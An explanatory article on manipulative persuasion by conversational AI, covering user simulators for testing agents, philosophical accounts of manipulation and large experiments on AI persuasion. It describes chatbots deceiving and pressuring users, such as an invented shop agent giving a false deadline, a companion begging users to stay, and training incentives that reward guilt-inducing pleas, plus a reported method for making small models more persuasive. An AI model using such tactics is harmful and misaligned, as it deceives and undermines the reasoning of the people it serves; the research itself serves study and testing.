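# Manipulative Persuasion by Conversational AI and the Ethics of Simulating Users

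## What conversational agents and simulated users are

A conversational agent is a computer system that holds a dialogue with a person. Examples include the help chat on a shop's website, general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps for friendship or romance. Talking to such a system can change what a person believes or does. Persuasion is any attempt to cause such a change through communication, and much of it is welcome, as when a health chatbot gives a smoker good reasons to stop. Some persuasion is manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Developers increasingly test agents with user simulators, which are programs that play the human side of the conversation.

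### How an agent adapts to its listener

Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. The model extends the text it is given, one word or piece of a word at a time. In a chat product, that text consists of the developer's instructions followed by the dialogue so far, including the agent's own replies. The instructions set the agent's job and manner, and the user usually never sees them.

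Many products also give the model facts about the user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a diet, from information in past chats. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when asked about lunch. OpenAI says that since April 2025 ChatGPT has curated memories from past chats in the background without being asked, whereas saved memories relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. Uploaded files and connected apps can also hold remembered facts, according to OpenAI's advice on deleting such facts.

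A conversational agent can adapt its appeal to a person's replies, while a leaflet makes the same case to everyone and its writer never learns where it lost a reader. Suppose an agent is asking for a donation and the other person writes that charities waste money. The model generates its reply from the conversation so far, including that objection, so a reply about audited accounts becomes more likely than another about hungry children. The developer doesn't need a separate program for tailoring. The agent can also ask a question first and build its appeal on the answer. This mechanism works equally well for giving relevant reasons and for applying targeted pressure. Only experiments can settle whether tailored appeals persuade people better.

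### How a simulated user tests an agent

Testers can score a translation program against a fixed set of sentences, but they can't test a dialogue this way because the agent's second reply depends on how the user responded to the first. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) review the usual methods and find drawbacks in each. Fixed test sets are cheap to reuse but contain no live user. Studies with recruited people capture real interaction, but they are expensive and hard to repeat exactly because participants tire and learn as they go. Companies can also observe live customers, which gives them many users but little control over who those users are, and a bad new version reaches real people before anyone has measured how bad it is. This last drawback is serious when testing for manipulation, because the test itself may harm people.

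A simulator gets round these problems by standing in for the person. With a language model, building one can be as simple as writing a description. The prompt in *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing agents that recommend products or films, contains the task, an optional persona (a description of the person to imitate), what that person is looking for, and the conversation so far. One version adds a separate prompt at each turn, which only decides whether to carry on. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, write the general task as

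P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ),

the probability of each possible next utterance uₜ, given the conversation up to the previous turn, Cₜ₋₁, and the background of the speaker, Ψ. An agent's reply comes about in much the same way, except that the stored facts describe the listener.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in full conversations with a simulated customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders, and the simulator has an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the instruction describes a customer who is in debt, sad and very brief, and who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The two models take turns until the simulator produces a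 stop marker. A program then compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent told the customer the right amounts.

A tester could use the same loop to look for manipulation. In this invented example, the tester writes a persona named Ruth, a retired teacher who is polite, in a hurry and uneasy about arguments. Her ten-day-old kettle leaks, and she wants her $40 back on her card. The shop's policy allows card refunds for thirty days. The simulator describes the leak and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, offers $45 in store credit and falsely says the offer ends tonight. Still following the persona, the simulator asks if Ruth could just have the refund. The agent replies that card refunds are slow and that most customers are happier with credit. The simulator accepts the credit, says thank you and stops.

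A rule can score the outcome. Here the agent fails because the database shows $45 of credit instead of a $40 refund. A second language model can read the transcript and score the conduct, flagging the false deadline. The rule alone would pass an agent that invented a deadline but still paid the refund. The tester can then replace Ruth with a blunt customer who quotes the policy and see whether the agent treats the two differently.

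Simulated conversations are easy to repeat, and testers need to repeat them because both models choose their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent succeeded on every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 but long since overtaken, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Similarly, a tester who ran a conversation only once would probably miss an agent that pressures Ruth one time in ten.

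The verdict still depends on whether a real Ruth would have given in. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put people in the simulator's place and found that simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

### From fixed rules to trained simulators

Simulated users existed before chatbots could write fluent text. Some early ones followed fixed rules, so they lacked the variety of real users. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) traces statistical simulators back to 1997. The first predicted each user action only from the system's previous action. Its answers fitted the question just asked but were often inconsistent with each other, so a simulated traveller could fly from New York to New York. Later designs gave the user a fixed goal. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping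 a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues) added a stack of things still to say. For a user looking for a central bar that serves beer, the stack starts with those requirements on top, followed by requests for the name, address and phone number, and a goodbye at the bottom. If the system suggests a wine bar, a correction is added to the top of the stack and said next.

These programs exchanged coded acts, such as a request for a phone number, in a narrow subject area. Language models removed that limit, and for a while researchers mostly told an ordinary assistant model to act like a customer. But developers train assistants to be clear and thorough, and people typing into a chat window are often neither. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulators. They used post-training (further training to instil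 a particular behaviour) to make a model produce the user's turns instead of the assistant's. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, also rewarded their simulator for conveying its whole task and for fooling a classifier that separates real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps, because a simulator trained against a fixed classifier soon learned a narrow trick that fooled it. Even so, just under half of the resulting conversations passed their combined test of faithfulness and naturalness.

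### Why persuasion and simulation belong together

According to the 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, researchers first modelled users so that dialogue systems could adapt to them, much as people adjust their wording and formality to their listener. Using the models for testing came later. These models can also help persuaders, because anyone who can predict how a listener will respond to five different appeals can choose the most effective one before speaking.

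A simulator that predicts how a listener will respond can also be used to train a speaker. Schatzmann and colleagues used the agenda-based simulator to train a tourist information system by trial and error over 60,000 simulated dialogues. The system earned 20 points for completing the task and lost one point for every turn it took. Its performance levelled off after about 25,000 dialogues. When 40 real people then tried it, 145 of their 160 dialogues ended with a suitable venue, so what the system had learned from simulated users carried over to human ones. The same procedure would train a persuader or a fraudster if a developer awarded the 20 points for a donation, a purchase or a disclosed password. Releasing good simulators therefore raises a question of misuse.

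The best simulator for training a conversational agent is not necessarily the best one for testing it. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) defines the two aims separately. Training requires simulated users who act as real users would at each point in the dialogue, while testing requires a correct prediction of how well the agent will do with real users. In the paper's experiments, one simulator sometimes beat another on the first aim and lost to it on the second. So a simulator that predicts well how often an agent will succeed with the public is not necessarily the best one for training an agent to manipulate people, and the reverse is also true.

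PersuasionForGood, an early research dataset, combined persuasion with the modelling of listeners before language models could do either well. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 typed dialogues between pairs of human online workers, one of whom was randomly assigned to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, the participants filled in questionnaires on personality, moral outlook, values and decision-making style, which gave each of them 23 psychological scores. Research assistants then labelled every sentence the persuaders wrote in 300 of the dialogues.

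Wang and colleagues distinguished ten strategies. Seven were appeals, among them logical argument, emotional stories, the charity's credentials, and a small request that prepares the way for a larger one. The other three were kinds of question, such as whether the listener had children or had given to charity before, asked partly to make later appeals more personal. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extroverted people. Questions about personal experience were associated with more donations among more neurotic people and fewer among people who valued authority. Wang and colleagues warned against reading much into these patterns, since the analysis covered only 252 people. But they described the next step as a system that would identify and tailor persuasive messages to individuals automatically. They said the people being persuaded should know that they are talking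 to a machine and should actively consent to the use of their psychological data.

The donations were real money. In the labelled conversations, more than a third of the people who agreed to donate later entered nothing when they typed the amount in private. A study that records only what people say in the chat can therefore overstate how much the conversation persuaded them.

### How researchers measure persuasion

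Persuaders in the donation study who explained how to give got more donations. The explanation may have helped, or, as Wang and colleagues point out, people who already meant to give may have asked how to do it. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so the data can't separate these possibilities.

A randomised control group can show whether a conversation caused a change in people. Researchers assign people by chance either to the conversation they want to study or to a comparison, such as a chat about an unrelated subject. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, generosity, stubbornness and everything else. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. The choice of comparison also matters, because an agent that has more effect than no conversation at all may still do no better than a leaflet.

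Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data. It helps guard against a common error, mistaking chance results for real effects. Ten strategies and 23 psychological scores make 230 possible pairings. Even if no strategy suited any kind of person better than another, about a dozen pairings would look like discoveries, because chance alone crosses the usual threshold one time in twenty. Readers who know which pairings the researchers named in advance can give the rest less weight.

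Researchers often report the size of an effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 20% of the control group donate and 25% of those who talked to the agent do, the effect is five percentage points. The same result might appear in a press release as a 25% increase, because five is a quarter of 20.

Other studies give an odds ratio, which is easier to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people donate at baseline, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles them to 0.5, which means one person donates for every two who don't, or 33%. That is a rise of 13 percentage points, to less than the 40% that "twice as likely" would suggest. Readers need the baseline to work out how many people changed their minds, because the same odds ratio raises a baseline of 50% to 67% and a baseline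 of 2% to just under 4%.

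## When influence counts as manipulation

A randomised experiment can show that a conversation changed people's minds, but not whether it did so fairly. An agent could raise donations by the same five percentage points whether it gives donors good reasons or invents a deadline. To tell these methods apart, researchers need a definition of manipulation, and their choice of definition determines what a tester will notice. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and tells them to be ashamed of a meal. A tester looking for social pressure would flag that message, but one looking for hidden influence might pass it because the shaming is quite open.

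### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a gym's chatbot is talking to a member who wants to cancel. There are at least five ways it could try to keep the member.

| Form of influence | How it works | What the gym's chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject | Points out that the member came twelve times last month and would pay more per visit without a membership |
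| Manipulation | Bypasses or undermines the listener's reasoning | Remembers that the member is anxious about their looks and brings up beach season |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | Says that cancelling takes ninety days when it takes one |
| Coercion | Leaves the listener only one acceptable option | Threatens to send the member's health notes to their employer |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options without removing any or much changing their cost | Lists "pause for a month" above "cancel" |

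These categories overlap. Deception is usually a kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also tell the truth. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. Nudges may or may not be manipulative. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. A nutrition label is not manipulative by that test. They are more suspicious of Minnesota's message to taxpayers that 90% of residents pay their taxes, because the figure was true but its purpose may have been hidden.

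Coercion is easier to distinguish from manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer in summer, or offers overtime pay, the staff can still refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she may leave them no acceptable alternative, but they still understand their situation and could explain afterwards exactly why they stayed, which a victim of manipulation often can't do.

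A definition of manipulation has to be narrower than all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell a smoker nothing new and still don't seem manipulative.

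### Must manipulation be hidden?

The most influential proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues define it as influencing someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without their awareness, or in ways that keep them from becoming aware of it. They support this with two cases about a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can weigh it, so if she drinks, the decision is her own. In the second, friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober, which is the better choice even by her own standards. Yet Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated her, because they influenced her without her knowing it.

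It isn't obvious what has to be hidden for a chatbot's influence to count as manipulation. Klenk considers the intended result, the psychological mechanism and the origin of the message. If the origin counted, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. Susser and colleagues partly answer the question with the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. People don't need to know the psychology behind the warnings, as long as they are right to assume that health officials want people to smoke less. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put the warnings there, that assumption would be false and the influence hidden. Customers presumably assume that a shopping assistant recommends what suits them, so an undisclosed commission could make its advice manipulative even if every sentence were true.

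Guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip even though she can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that the target of an open guilt trip either can't resist, in which case it is coercion, or can resist and has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply seems strained. A father who says he will worry still leaves his daughter more than one acceptable option, so he hasn't coerced her, and plenty of undisputed manipulation also works by getting people to act on bad reasons.

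Klenk also asks what happens when the victim notices the trick. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride. If manipulation has to stay hidden, this stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, although the salesman has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation in the strict sense requires success, but they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A tester can judge a practice before it has manipulated anyone, which removes much of this problem but doesn't resolve the one posed by guilt trips.

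The hidden-influence view remains in use despite the objections. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that alerts chatbot users to manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires. This is probably the most that can be defended against the objections.

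### Faulty states of mind and indifference to reasons

The philosopher Robert Noggle looked instead at the state of mind that a manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. For instance, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make their states of mind fall short of these standards. This account handles guilt trips well, because guilt can be out of proportion whether or not the target notices the tactic.

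Nagging is harder to explain. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times need not give a parent any false belief or misplaced emotion; the parent just gives up. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover all mistakes, including acting against one's own better judgement, which is how he thinks manipulative pressure works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a mental state faulty. In Noggle's original version, the manipulator must be aiming at a state he or she regards as faulty, while others apply an objective standard. The objective standard looks easier to apply to chatbots, since it is unclear whether a language model regards anything as faulty.

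Klenk's own account concerns what the manipulator fails to care about. By Klenk's 2021 definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two conditions hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Influence can be manipulative even when there are good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A parent who tricks a toddler into eating vegetables knows why vegetables are worth eating but doesn't try to show the child, so Klenk's definition applies. Klenk doesn't define manipulation as wrong, and he suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

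Someone can manipulate people even with sound arguments. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. She would presumably use slogans if they worked better. On Klenk's view, she is manipulating the voters because she chose her method in order to win, not to show them reasons.

This makes the account hard to apply to a transcript, since two chatbots could produce identical words while only one of them was manipulating the user. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons, but he presents this as an initial idea. The account may also cover too much. Developers who train an agent to win approval or hold attention usually don't reward it for showing users their reasons, so much ordinary chatbot output might count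 as manipulation. Klenk calls this risk a key challenge.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional. Their reason is that accidents and natural causes also influence people without their noticing, but people don't feel controlled when they find out. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, so under this requirement it may be unable to manipulate anyone by itself.

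Conscious intent may be too strict a requirement even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne, another philosopher, describes a woman who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Small children can also be manipulative long before they can form elaborate plans.

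Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI in terms that don't presuppose a mind. Their analysis has four parts:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour would increase the reward, or reduce the penalty, that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
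- **Harm:** on one definition, the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

An incentive is easiest to see in a causal diagram. Suppose a developer rewards a companion chatbot for every minute of conversation. A plea at the end of a chat makes the user feel guilty, so the user keeps talking and the reward rises. The diagram then has a path from the chatbot's action to its reward that runs through the user's guilt. Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition under which this path means the chatbot has an incentive to produce guilt.

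That incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation. The chatbot may never learn the tactic, because it had too little training or settled on another way to fill the time. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Even a system with random settings has a remote chance of producing highly manipulative text. More ordinarily, language models can imitate manipulative dialogue in the novels and web pages they learn from, which a developer who checks only the reward could miss. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so an incentive is a good reason to check for manipulation.

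Intent, in their sense, distinguishes a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that succeeds by chance. One possible test is to change what a behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a companion's pleas stopped prolonging chats. If it switched to cliffhangers, that would suggest it had been planning for longer chats all along. If it kept pleading, imitation would be the likelier explanation. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure such planning or on a threshold for it. Without the intent requirement, though, a system that tried one manipulative message by chance during training would count as a manipulator.

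The four-part analysis is an incomplete definition because it doesn't settle which parts an act must have to count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably required. They say that someone who knows about the influence and doesn't assent to it is facing coercion, which brings back the problem of the guilt trip. To judge harm, a tester also has to decide how the user would have changed without the system, and they admit that people's political values will affect that decision.

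It may be more productive to look at the people who built the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources of the missing intention, including the designers, the purpose of the product and the user. Alternatively, one could ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Klenk replaces intention with function. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whether or not any employee meant it to. Both approaches suit chatbots better than a search for the machine's state of mind, because investigators can learn from a company's records whether it rewarded longer conversations without checking how the chatbot prolonged them.

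Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other.

### Harm from the method and harm from the result

Experimenters need a definition they can apply to text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer one that requires neither intent nor covertness. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the user's decision-making.

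El-Sayed and colleagues then distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong a system does to people's autonomy or reasoning by the way it influences them, and outcome harm is the damage that follows from what they then believe or do. Manipulation involves process harm even if no outcome harm follows. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as in their example of an AI system that uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

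A law that applies only to harmful results will therefore cover different conduct from a test of tactics. In the invented shop example, the agent falsely told Ruth that the offer of store credit ended that night. If Ruth ignores the deadline and gets her refund, the law doesn't apply, but the lie still fails the test. If the agent had instead given a customer accurate advice that led to a ruinous purchase, the law might apply even though the advice would pass the test. The European Union's prohibition is narrower than either because it requires both a manipulative technique and actual or likely significant harm.

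Process harm can also be tested before a model's release, when testers can observe what the model writes but not what will happen to its future users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to test for it. The study separately measured how often models used manipulative tactics (propensity), as a proxy for process harm, and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed (efficacy), as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy because good arguments also change minds, and a person whose mind has changed may be no worse off.

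### Four cases

The differences between the accounts are easiest to see in particular conversations. Here are four invented ones:

- **The flood of facts.** A pension company's chatbot answers a question about fees with sixty accurate statistics, all of them favourable to its own fund. The customer gives up checking and signs.
- **The guilty donor.** A children's charity's chatbot reminds a user of the $6 coffee they have just mentioned and says that the same money would have bought a child's supper.
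- **The long goodbye.** A user says goodnight, and a companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely and begs them to stay.
- **The false lover.** A criminal's chatbot poses for weeks as a man in love, then asks for $2,000 for an operation.

The verdicts below follow from the definitions, though the philosophers behind them might dispute some.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons | Incentive, intent, covertness, harm |
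|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of facts | Yes, if the customer can't tell how one-sided the selection is | Yes, if it draws attention away from what matters | Yes, if the company chose volume only because it sells | Incentive likely; the rest depends on details |
| Guilty donor | No | Yes, if the guilt is out of proportion | Yes, if the charity would use whatever raised most | Incentive likely; little covertness or harm |
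| Long goodbye | Partly: the plea is open but the commercial motive may not be | Yes, if the user feels guilty about a loneliness that doesn't exist | Yes, if the developer trained it only to prolong chats | Incentive likely; covertness and harm vary |
| False lover | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four, though the clearest intent is the criminal's |

The false lover's scam counts as manipulation on every account, although for different reasons. The scammer hides who they are and what they want, produces a false belief and a misplaced love, and cares only about getting the money. If the victim sees through the scam in the second week, Susser and colleagues would say the practice was manipulative but, strictly speaking, no manipulation took place. A test based on tactics would flag the messages whether or not the victim was fooled.

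The flood of facts could be manipulative even if the statistics are true. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow aren't rational persuasion and come closer to disguised manipulation. Sixty figures in plain English could have the same effect on someone with only ten minutes to consider them, but they might be good evidence for a pension analyst who had asked for them. A tester who sees only the chatbot's side of the conversation can't tell these situations apart.

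The accounts disagree most about the guilty donor. On the hidden-influence view, the appeal isn't manipulation because it is open. On Noggle's view, the answer depends on how guilty the user ought to feel, and someone who thinks that well-off people owe poor children far more than they give may find the guilt entirely fitting. The good cause doesn't change whether the appeal is manipulative, but it could help justify the appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. The charity has another way, since it could explain what a donation pays for.

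Researchers have also recorded the long goodbye in real companion apps. Whether it deceives users depends on what they believe. El-Sayed and colleagues see a risk of deception whenever a system without feelings gives the impression of having them. But a user may know that the companion is software and feel guilty anyway, in which case the plea doesn't rely on a false belief. It can still count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because the guilt doesn't suit the situation, and on Klenk's if the developer trained the companion only to prolong chats.

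Across the four cases, the accounts agree on cases where a system lies about who is speaking or what they want, but differ on open pressure and on true statements that the listener can't properly weigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill advises identifying the particular feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. A tester who follows this advice would record "claimed to be lonely" or "gave a false deadline" instead of just "manipulative", so readers who hold different definitions could use the same results.

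## Experiments on changing opinions and actions

To measure the efficacy of persuasive chatbots, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to talk with them and recorded what the participants thought or did afterwards. A transcript can show that a chatbot invented a deadline, but not whether the user believed it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. The team recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had them talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political stances. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations had to last at least two turns, could run to ten, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive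 conversation, and the team measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

A ten-point effect on this scale is an average. Everyone might have moved ten points, or a fifth of participants might have moved fifty and the rest not at all, so the effect doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

Conversations persuaded people more than static messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, moved readers' opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither customised messages nor long exchanges with a chatbot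 beat a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the studies their result contradicts were smaller. But the advantage they found may come partly from the number of claims, since a nine-minute conversation has room for many more than a 200-word message.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training could make a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

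Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. On freely available models, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough to run on a good laptop, and with this method it matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful dialogues did not make them measurably more persuasive. So a persuader without a large budget can still persuade effectively with a small model and a good predictor of how listeners will respond, although collecting the conversations to train the predictor isn't cheap.

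Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, a much smaller gain than fears of political "microtargeting" would suggest. The team gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Models without this data could still respond to the participant's replies, so the experiment measured only how much data supplied beforehand adds to ordinary conversation.

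The instructions given to the models mattered more. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories, are well-regarded techniques for human persuaders, but both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

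*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same fact-heavy instruction affected models differently. It made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it cut the share of people persuaded from about 17 percentage points to 13.

Telling models to use more facts also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, after comparing a sample of its ratings with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But the instruction to use more facts reduced the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for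 ever more facts may run out of reliable ones. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

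### From opinions to signatures

It's easy to tell a chatbot that it has a point, but people don't always do what they say they will, as Wang and colleagues found with donations.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that measured actions directly, with 14,779 UK adults. A chatbot tried to get participants to sign a real petition, on a subject like nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that this was its aim. The researchers counted only participants who went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign. The control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

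The persuasive chat raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. These figures count people, unlike the opinion scores in the *Science* study. The effects on donations were smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave the campaigning organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote eight sets of instructions. Seven each used one approach:

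- stirring up empathy and outrage
- making a definite plan for when and how to sign
- telling people they are the sort who act on their values
- leading them through a series of growing commitments
- getting them to imagine regretting inaction
- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves.

The eighth let the model choose among all seven and did best, at 23.7 points. Definite plans came next at 21.2. Facts about the issue came last at 16.2, although they were among the best ways to change opinions.

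Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the methods that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, as would be expected if opinion change were a good guide to action. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, especially as the eight strategies differed so little in the signatures they produced. Participants' reports of how much they learned give firmer evidence. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people felt they had learned most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they produced no more signatures than the others (−0.15). The second experiment gave almost the same result.

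One likely explanation is that the two effects happened to different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. For example, someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons has little room to change their opinion, but may never have signed a petition against them.

Opinions and actions may still be related, since the chats raised both, but ranking methods by their effect on opinions can give the wrong order for their effect on behaviour. A developer who tested a chatbot only for its effect on opinions could approve instructions that hardly change minds but are very good at getting people to sign, pay or share. The *Science* study found that personal data adds little to the effect on opinions, which may not hold for purchases or donations.

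### AI against expert persuaders

Charities and campaigns already employ people to persuade others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, they rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

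| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research and five practice chats | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight hours more | 9.7 |
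| AI held to human speed and length | Instructions only | About 10 |
| AI | Instructions only | 13 to 14 |

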